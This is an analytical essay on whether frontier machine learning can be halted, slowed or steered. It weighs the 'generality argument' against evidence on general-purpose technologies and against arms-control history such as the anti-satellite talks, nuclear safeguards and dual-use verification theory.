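# Why general-purpose machine learning is hard to halt or steer away from harm, and how far the argument holds

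## What is claimed, and what halting and steering mean

In machine learning, a computer works out from examples how to perform a task instead of following a programmer's instructions. For decades most machine learning systems did one thing, such as reading handwritten addresses or playing chess. Attention has now shifted to general-purpose models, each of which can do many kinds of task. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude write prose, translate, solve mathematical problems and produce working code. Almost a billion people use such systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

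Some people want to halt AI development, which means stopping a stated kind of development for a time or for good. Others want to steer it, which means letting development continue while preventing or delaying particular abilities or uses. Restraint here means halting, slowing and steering together. Many executives, strategists and sceptics of arms control give both groups much the same reply, that machine learning is too broadly useful, and too hard to divide by purpose, for anyone to halt or steer it. This reply, the generality argument, consists of several claims. Its strength depends on exactly what someone wants to stop and on what "cannot" means in "it cannot be stopped".

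### From data to a working model

Modern models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, puts the number of weights in the billions or trillions. A computer finds the weights by training, rather than an engineer choosing them. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. If L(w) is the error of a network with weights w, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number. For a language model, the error at first measures how badly it predicted the next fragment of a text. The network picks up whatever helps with the prediction, though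 the procedure doesn't specify subjects such as chemistry, law or programming.

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data from the internet, and can filter out examples that contain dangerous knowledge at this stage. They then pre-train the model on all of that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training uses compute, which means either the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), or the chips that perform it. The result is a base model, which has wide abilities but is not specialised for any particular task.

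Post-training adjusts the weights further, with less compute and a lot of human labour. Developers may train the model on material from one field, such as radiological images. They may also reward it for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that are correct. They can also train it to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Finally, they build software around the model, including filters that block dangerous questions or answers, a web browser, and code that lets the model plan and act over many steps as an "agent". ChatGPT is a product built this way, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside it.

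Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions. Much of the recent improvement in models has come from letting them compute for longer during inference, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. A model's ability therefore no longer depends only on the size of its training run.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor users, change the filters or switch the model off. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards more easily, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

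Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the same report's estimate, and few organisations can pay. Frontier models are those among the most capable at a given time. The newsletter writer Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026) that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up, though rankings in this field can change within months. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI also build frontier models. The International AI Safety Report's wider list of leading language systems for late 2025 included Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent, and others from France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland.

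### The argument in five premises

People who use the generality argument seldom set it out in full. Assembled from their statements, it goes like this:

1. Breadth: machine learning is useful almost everywhere, so restricting it is costly almost everywhere.
2. Inseparability: the same methods and the same models serve harmful and harmless ends.
3. Substitution: if one developer stops, others continue.
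4. Diffusion: abilities become cheaper and people copy them, so restrictions decay.
5. No chokepoint: there is no input that is necessary, that few suppliers provide, and that somebody could control.

Therefore halting or steering machine learning is infeasible.

Each premise supports a different part of the argument. Breadth alone shows only that restriction means giving up benefits, and societies give up a lot for safety in other fields. Inseparability means that restriction can't avoid this loss by removing the harmful part and keeping the rest. The underlying property is usually called dual use. The standard example is a model that finds flaws in software, which the software's owner can use to repair them and an intruder can use to break in. Because of substitution, a company or country can't halt development by stopping alone. Substitution doesn't prevent a stop that every capable developer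 joins, or that someone can impose on all of them, so the argument also needs the absence of a chokepoint. A party that could withhold an input every developer needs could stop the substitutes too. Diffusion means that a restriction that holds this year may fail in five, though someone who wanted only the five years would not count that as a failure.

It follows that somebody can accept four of the premises and still reject the conclusion, and this is roughly where several well-known authors stand.

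The most compact statement of the argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computation, and that if one company held back, its rivals would soon produce the same thing. If the democracies stopped together, he expected authoritarian countries to carry on, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop. But he also recommended that democracies deny those countries chips and chip-making machines, which he expected to slow them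 by a few years, so he accepted the fifth premise only with qualification.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, a founder of Scale AI. They write that AI spans virtually every sector and has both civilian and military uses, that governments see it as a means to dominance, and that voluntary industry pauses "cannot change this reality". They still want states to track AI chips, which they compare to uranium, and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance.

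A June 2026 opinion piece in Geopolitical Monitor argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology because a model is code, which people can copy and pass on, and because almost everybody uses AI. Inspectors can follow nuclear technology through physical supply chains, and only a small, specialised group uses it. The piece still calls for safeguards and acknowledges that governments can monitor servers and chips.

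By contrast, Aguirre, a physicist, wrote in March 2025 that superhuman general AI is "far from inevitable". His case depends on rejecting the fifth premise. He argues that because a handful of companies make the specialised chips, governments could put hard caps on the compute used to train and run a model, and could check compliance through the supply chain and security features in the chips. He thinks the political will is missing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a 1 December post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls for an American pause in AI research and development "as soon as possible", followed by talks with China on an international slowdown.

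### Four things one might want to stop

Aguirre wants more of what he calls Tool AI, systems that do not combine all three of high autonomy, wide generality and superhuman intelligence, and he expects great things of them in medicine and science. He therefore does not want to stop machine learning as a whole. Many debates over whether AI "can be stopped" go wrong because there are at least four possible targets and the two sides have different ones in mind.

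The widest target is all machine learning, including spam filters and the software that reads X-rays. No one cited above proposes to halt all of it. The generality argument is easiest to make against a halt this broad, but refuting that proposal does little to refute narrower ones.

A second possible target is frontier training, the computations that produce the most capable models. Rules that target it usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they apply. Aguirre's caps are of this kind, although he would cap inference as well. Lifland's pause is broader and would cover AI research and development generally, as well as the large training runs.

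One can also target a single dangerous ability, such as skill at designing biological weapons, without otherwise restricting the training of capable models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed something close to this. Models above a compute threshold would have to pass outside tests for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model's release only if it failed these tests. Amodei compares this to aircraft regulation, where a regulator can ground an aircraft without banning aviation.

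The narrowest target is a single use, where the ability remains available and a rule governs what people do with it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) report the sceptics' view that a technology with countless civilian applications will be exceptionally hard to control. They agree that a ban on all military applications of AI is "likely infeasible", but say that states might well prohibit or regulate specific military uses. Amodei's proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement is this type of rule.

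These targets correspond loosely to the stages of developing and using a model. A halt to frontier training acts on pre-training, which uses most of the compute. Developers can restrict a single ability through the training data, in post-training, or when they decide whether to release the model. A rule on use applies at inference and mostly restricts what people do with the model.

A measure can affect more people than it was meant to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Geopolitical Monitor, the company took its new model offline for everybody because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

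Slowing is a separate matter because it can apply to any of the four. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for a slower pace but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

### Four meanings of "infeasible"

The word "infeasible" causes as much confusion as the target. Scharre and Lamberth separate whether an arms-control measure is desirable from whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its horrors. Feasibility depends on whether states can say clearly what is forbidden, comply, and check on one another, and on how many of them have to take part. People discussing AI regularly use "infeasible" to cover both questions, so it helps to split the word into four claims.

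A speaker who calls a restriction infeasible may mean that nobody could enforce it, because developers would break the rule and others could not detect or prevent this. Whether that is true depends mostly on chips, data centres and inspection methods. The speaker may instead mean that the restriction is not worthwhile, because a country would lose more in medicine, income or military strength than it would gain in safety. That depends on economics and on the size of the danger. Or the speaker may mean that the parties will not agree. A rule could be enforceable, and worthwhile if everyone joined, and still not be adopted because the United States or China declines to sign. Sometimes the speaker misuses the word and means only that the restriction should not be adopted.

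Agreeing on limits and enforcing them are separate problems, and one can arise without the other. In the early twentieth century, states agreed on limits to submarine warfare and aerial bombing, then found in wartime that they could not fight within them. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect voluntary pauses to work but have considerable confidence in coercion, so they see agreement as a much bigger obstacle than enforcement. Showing how to verify a limit on training compute answers the claim about enforcement, but not the objection of a minister who thinks the limit would let a rival dominate the century.

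Amodei mixes these meanings in one sentence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The second reason concerns what a stop would give up, and the third is a reason to think a stop unnecessary. Only the first comes close to addressing feasibility, because it assumes that authoritarian states would carry on, which is a claim about whether a stop could be agreed. None of the three shows that a stop would be impossible to enforce. He had argued that point in January and may be relying on it, but the November sentence on its own supports a claim about what is possible with reasons about what is wise.

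The scope of the claim also shifts. That sentence refers to "AI development" without qualification, but the rest of the essay outlines legislation that would slow frontier development and set speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei evidently thinks considerable restraint on frontier development is feasible. He adds that he and his colleagues would stop if they came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so at least one developer could stop.

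Lifland quotes the sentence in full and focuses his answer on agreement. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so he concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. To find out whether China is willing, he would have the United States pause first, partly to show Beijing that the offer is serious, and then negotiate hard. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and even then it would go as slowly as it could without losing.

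## Machine learning as a general-purpose technology

In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used the term "general-purpose technologies" for technologies as broad as machine learning seems to be, and argued that a handful of them drive whole eras of growth. Steam and electricity are the usual examples. If machine learning is also a general-purpose technology, the generality argument's premise about breadth is sound, but that alone would not show that nobody can restrict machine learning.

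### The three marks

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identify three features of general-purpose technologies: many sectors use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. The electric motor has all three features.

An electric motor turns current into rotation, which nearly every industry needs, whether for a lathe, a pump or a tram. But electricity took time to become pervasive. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) note in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* that it at first went mainly into street lighting and street railways, and that washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators came later. It spread partly because engineers kept improving it, making power cheaper and motors smaller, so that uses that would have been absurd for the first motors became ordinary.

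Complementary invention is less obvious but more important. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel, but the large gains went to owners who gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's remark that the gains from electric motors "were not limited to a reduction in energy costs".

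The marks of a general-purpose technology reinforce each other. Better motors made it more profitable to redesign factories and appliances, and demand from the redesigned factories made it more profitable to improve motors. Most inventions have no such loop. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as a contrast. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, then returned to its old rate of growth from a permanently higher level.

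Complementary invention is also slow and expensive. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records, which found that costs fell only after several years and only in some places. Hospitals with few health IT workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years later.

### Does machine learning qualify?

Goldfarb and colleagues tested this with 202 million American job postings from 2010 to 2019. They picked 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging, including machine learning, robotics, blockchain and CRISPR gene editing, and looked for postings that asked for skills in each. They measured pervasiveness with a Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if a technology's postings were spread evenly across industries and 1 if they were all in one industry. They measured continuing improvement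 by the number of research jobs and by those jobs' share of all the technology's postings. For complementary invention, they calculated the Gini coefficient for research jobs only.

Six of the 21 technologies often appeared in the same job postings, so machine learning represents all six in the rankings, which leaves 16 technologies to compare. In 2019 machine learning ranked fifth for pervasiveness, first for the number of research jobs, fourth for the share of its postings that were for research, and first for how widely those research jobs were spread. No other technology ranked near the top on all four measures. CRISPR had the highest share of research jobs, at 71%, but hardly any industry used it. Telecommunications was the most pervasive, but only 1.6% of its postings were for research.

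Postings that asked for machine learning rose from about 7,000 in 2010 to 152,000 in 2019, and the Gini coefficient for its research jobs fell from 0.86 to 0.60. The same test in 2010 would have missed machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues claim only that machine learning is more likely than the other technologies to be a general-purpose technology, since nobody knows what score a technology must reach to count as one. Job postings also show what employers hope to do, which may differ from what they end up doing.

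Patents also suggest that AI is a general-purpose technology. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of identifying AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019: keywords, citations to AI research, a classification by the World Intellectual Property Organization, and a broad one by the US patent office. It measures how fast each set of patents grew, how varied the later patents citing it were, and how many other fields its patents also belonged to. All four sets looked general-purpose, the narrow keyword set most of all. But the sets ranged from 54,000 to 595,000 patents, and all four methods agreed on only 1.37% of the 732,000 patents that at least one identified. The finding that AI is general-purpose therefore holds under all four definitions, but a law restricting "AI" would cover very different things depending on which definition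 its drafters chose.

Both studies stop in 2019, before ChatGPT. The main assessment of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, is a June 2025 OECD paper by Calvino, Haerle and Liu. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* concludes that the technology "appears to exhibit" all three marks, and warns that productivity gains may not come at once. According to a trade-press summary, PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, the paper found generative AI patents in more than 21 areas of application. Software had the most, with about 32,800, followed by the life and medical sciences with about 6,000. Later patents cited more than 80% of the generative AI patents within three years, and citations to those published in 2018 came from 34 fields of technology. WIPO reported in a 2026 update that patenting has since sped up further.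 However, patents record invention, and a technology can generate many of them before ordinary firms use it much.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues are more confident in the most recent review, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), where they find evidence of all three marks of a general-purpose technology. Their examples of complementary invention are coding assistants, robot software and ChatGPT, which began as a more convenient way to use models that OpenAI already had. They also think generative AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", a tool like the microscope that makes research more productive. They hedge both conclusions because much depends on whether firms reorganise around the technology.

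### Many uses, or wide use?

The main dissent came from Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*. They accepted that AI had many uses but denied that it was widely used, and they thought a general-purpose technology must meet both conditions. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4% of American job postings in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.1% in construction. They also argued that AI had close substitutes. Firms could analyse their business or screen job applicants without it, so "the whole system would not fall apart" if they went back to older methods.

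They preferred to call AI a large technical system, in which chips, data, algorithms and the firms that supply them all have to advance together. This view does not support the generality argument, because a system that needs several inputs at once gives a government several places to intervene.

Their adoption figures are now badly out of date, and so is their description of neural networks as tied to single tasks. The distinction between many uses and wide use has aged better. Baily and colleagues collected the recent American surveys, and the answers depend heavily on whom the surveyors ask and what they count as use:

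| Respondents | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of US firms (Census Bureau) | The firm uses AI of any kind | March 2026 | about 17% |
| Firms in McKinsey's survey, many of them large | The firm uses AI | November 2025 | 88% |
| US workers (Gallup) | Has used AI at work | late 2025 | 50% |
| US workers (Gallup) | Uses AI at work every day | late 2025 | 13% |
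| US workers (Pew Research Center) | Uses AI for at least some of their work | September 2025 | 21% |

The gap between 17% and 88% comes mostly from sampling. The Census Bureau surveys 200,000 firms, few of them large, and counts a bakery with four employees the same as Walmart. McKinsey uses a convenience sample in which big corporations are heavily represented. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI. The rise from 2.8% to 17% is not directly comparable either, because the Census Bureau asked about machine learning in one survey and AI of every kind in the other.

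Counts of individual users have the same weakness, because a weekly count includes someone who only asked for one recipe. ChatGPT had over 200 million weekly users in August 2024, according to OECD figures reported by PPC Land. The International AI Safety Report's newer estimate of almost one billion people covers users of any AI system.

Heavy use of machine learning is still concentrated in certain sectors and occupations. In May 2026, 31% of job postings in the American information sector mentioned AI skills, against an average of 7% across all sectors. When Anthropic's researchers sorted millions of conversations with Claude by occupation, programmers and scientists were far over-represented, while occupations that employ almost 88% of American workers had no more than roughly their share of conversations. Machine learning is general-purpose in its reach and in the inventions it prompts,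 and it is becoming so in everyday use, which is enough to support the breadth premise.

### What a halt would give up

The breadth of machine learning's uses doesn't by itself show that the technology can't be restricted. If machine learning were abolished, people would lose all the benefit it would otherwise have brought them each year, which is very large because the uses are so broad. If only frontier training were halted, people could keep using existing models, so they would lose only the additional benefit that better models would have brought. Breadth alone doesn't determine how large that additional benefit is.

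E(t) would also keep growing during a halt on frontier training. Most firms have barely started on complementary invention and could continue it for years using today's models. Running those models would also get cheaper. Baily and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, roughly quadrupled the text a model can process per second for about the same power. The halt would also leave older systems running, including the pre-ChatGPT machine learning systems that topped Goldfarb and colleagues' rankings in 2019.

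The best reply is that G(t) − E(t) may be most of the value. Goldfarb and colleagues write that electricity's later innovations, rather than street lighting and street railways, drove most of the productivity growth. Computing is a stronger example. Baily and colleagues point out that engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of system design by the end of the 1940s, but productivity surged only some fifty years later. A country that had frozen its computers at the 1950 model would have kept every existing use but lost nearly all the value of computing. Halting improvement would also break the feedback loop between machine learning and its users. Like the light bulb, machine learning would then bring a one-time gain that fades as adoption nears completion. The loss would be larger still if AI speeds up research in general.

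Economists disagree about the size of the gains by a factor of ten or more. World Commerce Review's *Should AI stay or should AI go?* cites optimists who expect AI to add 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for 10 to 20 years, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects about 0.1% a year. A one-year halt would delay all of this growth by a year if it came entirely from new models and not from wider use of existing ones, an assumption unfavourable to restraint. Income in each following year would then be 1 to 1.5% lower than otherwise on the optimists' numbers, and 0.1% lower on Acemoglu's, until the technology matured and the delayed economy caught up. On the same assumption, a permanent halt would lower income by about 9% to 26% by the end of the period on the optimists' numbers, and by 1 to 2% on Acemoglu's.

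People who expect AI to take over scientific research would call all of these figures far too low, and they may be right. But they should also raise their estimate of the dangers, because a model good enough to transform medicine within a few years could do very serious harm if people misused it or lost control of it. Someone who expects the next models to be only modestly better has less to fear from them and less to lose from a pause. The case for a halt depends heavily on how large the danger is and how long the halt would last. Knowing that the technology has many uses doesn't settle which of these views is right.

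Dependence makes restraint harder in a different way. Vannuccini and Prytkova's claim that firms could go back to their older methods was largely true when they wrote it, but it becomes less true each time a firm rebuilds a department around a model and lets the old software and skills go, much as a factory designed around individual motors had no shafts to return to. Users who depend on existing models would keep them under a halt on new training, so their dependence mostly makes it harder to abolish models already in use. Investors, however, have a strong reason to oppose anything that might shrink future demand. Baily and colleagues describe a wave of irreversible spending on data centres and power generation in anticipation of massive demand, and there will be more people financing it next year. Restraint therefore probably does become politically harder over time. This is a reason to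 restrain early if one is going to restrain at all, and seems a poor reason for never trying.

### What governments did with electricity and cars

Governments regulate electricity, though none could have abolished it once homes and factories ran on it. They set standards for wiring and appliances, control how power companies operate, and in many places allow only licensed electricians to do certain work. Cars are almost as pervasive, and the rules are stricter. Drivers need a licence, manufacturers have to meet safety and emissions standards before selling a model, and the police can arrest drunk drivers. Cities close whole streets to traffic. Countries around the world banned leaded petrol for cars without stopping people from driving.

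Breadth of use made abolition unthinkable in both cases, but it also meant that narrow rules caused comparatively little loss, because banning one use preserves nearly all of a technology's value. A ban on drunk driving, for example, costs the economy almost nothing. The breadth premise is therefore a weak argument against restricting a single use or a single dangerous ability, unless the harmful part is impossible to separate from the rest.

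These precedents offer less support for halting frontier training. Emissions limits pushed manufacturers to fit catalytic converters, but regulators did not stop engineers from developing a better engine. The rules also relied on inspectors being able to test a car's brakes or measure its exhaust without guessing what the driver would use the car for. Machine learning may not allow equivalent tests.

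## Dual use: telling harmful work from harmless work

Chemical plants, rockets and computer programs are dual-use, which makes them harder to inspect than a car's brakes, which can be tested without knowing what the driver is planning. In arms control, "dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses, though biologists and computer scientists also apply the term to work that could help criminals or terrorists.

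The label "dual use" does very little to separate harmful work from harmless work, because it fits almost all technology. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, give two examples from chemistry. The doctor who first made nitroglycerine studied its ability to lower blood pressure, and Alfred Nobel used it to develop dynamite. Fritz Haber won a Nobel Prize for making ammonia from its elements, a process fertiliser producers still rely on, and he was also a driving force behind the use of chlorine and phosgene as weapons in the First World War.

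Every modern arms-control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use cannot by itself make control infeasible. Anyone who claims that harmful and harmless machine learning are inseparable must therefore show why they are harder to tell apart, or harder to check, than warships and cargo ships. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), offers the most developed theory of why that might be. It replaces the single label "dual use" with two properties, distinguishability and integration.

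### What inspectors need to see, and what else they would learn

States that sign an arms-control agreement want to catch each other cheating, but they don't want foreign inspectors to find out where they are weak. Distinguishability determines how much checking they need. It is the ease with which an observer can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one, and it depends on four attributes:

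- Physical properties. A battleship has armour and heavy guns that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a microbe may look the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory.
- The development process. The military and civilian versions may need different factories and methods, or the same ones.
- Doctrine and deployment, meaning where and how the armed forces use the technology. By the 1970s the superpowers kept many nuclear missiles in underground silos, and they launched civilian rockets from pads above ground.
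- Speed of conversion. If it takes two years to turn a civilian factory over to weapons, other states have two years in which to notice.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe take the idea from the economics of general-purpose technologies and measure it by a technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. Integration matters because inspectors of a widely used technology learn more than whether a state is keeping an agreement. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones, and one sends inspectors to the other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors would learn how the country could build every other kind of military drone in a war, and therefore which factories to bomb. They might also see power systems that a commercial rival would like to copy.

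Roughly, the price of an agreement is the amount of monitoring it needs multiplied by the secrets that each inspection gives away. States can tolerate a high value of one if the other is low. The four combinations look like this:

| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is the technology used? | Expected difficulty | Case | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Slight | Intercontinental missiles after 1970 | Limits in the SALT agreements, without on-site inspection |
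| Yes | Widely | Inspections would reveal a lot, but states can often do without them | Warships | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which each state checked through its own intelligence |
| No | Narrowly | States need intrusive inspections, but can live with them | Nuclear technology | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with international inspections |
| No | Widely | States need intrusive inspections and cannot accept them | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970 | Nothing |

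Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone".

### Twenty-four technologies

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as platforms for weapons, in the modern era. They drew candidates from published lists and checked them against the text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out mere components, such as computer chips, and things that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity. For each technology, researchers using their code book describe the four attributes of distinguishability, weigh them against one another and choose a rating of "high" or "low". They grade integration separately for military and civilian use. Because some technologies changed category over time, the 24 became 29 episodes. For each episode, they searched the agreements and negotiating records for signs that the difficulty of detection,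 or the fear of disclosure, had limited what states could accept.

Five episodes fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and had 184 member states in 2022. The convention bans the weapons outright but, as Brackmann and colleagues point out, it has no verification regime, so members have no system of inspections to find out whether anyone is making them.

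States did better elsewhere. They reached agreements in both episodes where the technology was distinguishable and narrow, and in three of the six where it was narrow but hard to distinguish. They also agreed to many limits in the other sixteen episodes, which mostly involved conventional weapons such as aircraft and artillery. They often verified these limits by spying or by letting inspectors in only at certain places and times.

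Long-range rockets are the most persuasive case because the military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart while the same two governments were negotiating. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT negotiations succeeded. Surveillance satellites had also improved, and the two arsenals had become more equal, which made limits more attractive. Still, how easily military and civilian technology can be told apart can evidently change, and engineers may change it without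 intending to.

### Why the anti-satellite talks failed

Satellites moved in the opposite direction. Early ones could do only a few things, and observers could recognize many spy satellites by their polar orbits, which let them photograph each new strip of territory as the Earth turned. In 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit. It had no verification provisions because American officials expected their own intelligence agencies to notice a violation.

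In the 1970s the superpowers turned from Moon missions to space stations, and civilian spacecraft became capable of many more manoeuvres close to other objects in orbit. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach to disable it, and an observer with a telescope can't tell which the crew intends. The Soviets feared that the American Space Shuttle might attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans thought that Soviet docking exercises could be cover for developing a weapon. By then satellites also guided conventional forces and served shipping companies and surveyors, so inspecting one for a hidden weapon could reveal a lot about how the other side would fight.

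The American and Soviet governments both saw that a race to build anti-satellite weapons could make war more likely, and in 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a ban that each side could verify. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the Shuttle to be on the list of forbidden systems. The Americans refused because they regarded it as a civilian vehicle, but they struggled to find a way to prove it. The Americans, in turn, suspected the Soviets of hiding weapons on satellites. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended détente.

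The Soviets made new proposals in the early 1980s, and the Reagan administration rejected them. In its 1984 report to Congress, the administration described both halves of the dead zone. Some systems built for other missions were inherently able to attack satellites, which made a comprehensive ban impossible to verify, and letting the Soviets inspect American spacecraft could create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing secrets. The last attempt, from 1987 to 1989, also failed. American officials stressed that a ban would need on-site inspection, but they would not accept the exposure of secrets that inspection would bring.

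Vaynman and Volpe count three failures to limit anti-satellite weapons, but the appendix to their article lists only two. It leaves out the early 1980s, when Washington rejected Moscow's proposals. The number matters less than the agreements the same governments reached on other weapons. They signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while the first satellite talks were making no progress, and in 1987 they agreed to elaborate inspections for intermediate-range missiles. General hostility therefore can't be the whole explanation. A simpler one is that the United States wanted anti-satellite weapons. It successfully tested one in 1985, and a government that wants a weapon has good reason to describe its reluctance to limit it as a verification problem.

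### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Harmful nuclear work is at least as hard to tell from harmless work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a plant that reprocesses spent fuel yields plutonium. Civilian and weapons programmes can follow the same path until somebody builds the weapon, and a country that already has enough enriched uranium or plutonium can do that quickly. The US State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be nearest to a bomb.

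American officials realised as early as 1955 that inspectors might need complete access to civilian plants. Ten years later, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that inspectors at a centrifuge plant would have continuous access to the perimeter of the buildings and would measure the electricity and uranium going in, and the enriched product and leftover uranium coming out. The uranium coming out should match the uranium going in, so a plant that secretly diverted some would have a gap in its accounts.

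Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and opened their civilian facilities to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they kept the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. The chief American negotiator admitted that a more comprehensive definition of forbidden activities was "not possible".

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted this level of intrusion because nuclear technology has so few uses. It produces electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, and it is mostly kept apart from other activities, partly for safety. An inspector who sees all of a country's reactors learns very little about its tanks. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors as spies, but the only secrets they feared losing were nuclear trade secrets. They also saw an advantage in being inspected,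 because Moscow would have less reason to attack West Germany if it could see that the country was not building a bomb.

Nuclear safeguards have had to be strengthened repeatedly. India used plutonium from an ostensibly civilian reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, and in response the main supplier countries began to make their exports conditional on inspections. After Iraq's hidden weapons programme came to light in the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency obtained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. Nuclear inspectors have never had a perfect test for telling harmful from harmless work, so requiring one before agreeing to restrict machine learning would set a higher standard than nuclear safeguards have met.

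### How far to trust the theory

The evidence covers 24 technologies, but everything the theory says about the dead zone rests on five episodes. One of these is motor vehicles, which states would probably have had little reason to limit even if checking had been easy. The grades are also judgements, and the researchers who devised the theory wrote the grading rules. They start a new episode for both rockets and satellites at 1970, and choosing a different year, or not splitting them at all, would change the results.

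Some of the predictions are also hard to falsify. Vaynman and Volpe treat the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their view of the dead zone because it lacks verification, but someone told only that agreements in the dead zone were doomed would have predicted no convention at all. For narrow technologies that are hard to distinguish, they count both the nuclear agreement and the failed missile freeze of 1964 as consistent with the theory. The comparisons over time, and between satellites and missiles in the same years, are better evidence than the tally of cases that fit.

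The chemical industry supplies almost every other industry, yet chemical weapons are subject to international inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemicals according to their intended use, and its inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 99% of declared stockpiles. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, and got a treaty they could accept. Only a few military units specialised in chemical weapons. It seems that states refuse inspectors when a technology has wide military use, and that wide civilian use only makes inspection harder.

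Coercion can overcome a state's refusal to be inspected, but inspectors may still struggle to tell military work from civilian work. After the First World War the Allies had to check some 7,000 German factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. Inspectors made repeated surprise visits, and Germany had little choice but to let them in. Rheinmetall still produced artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment.

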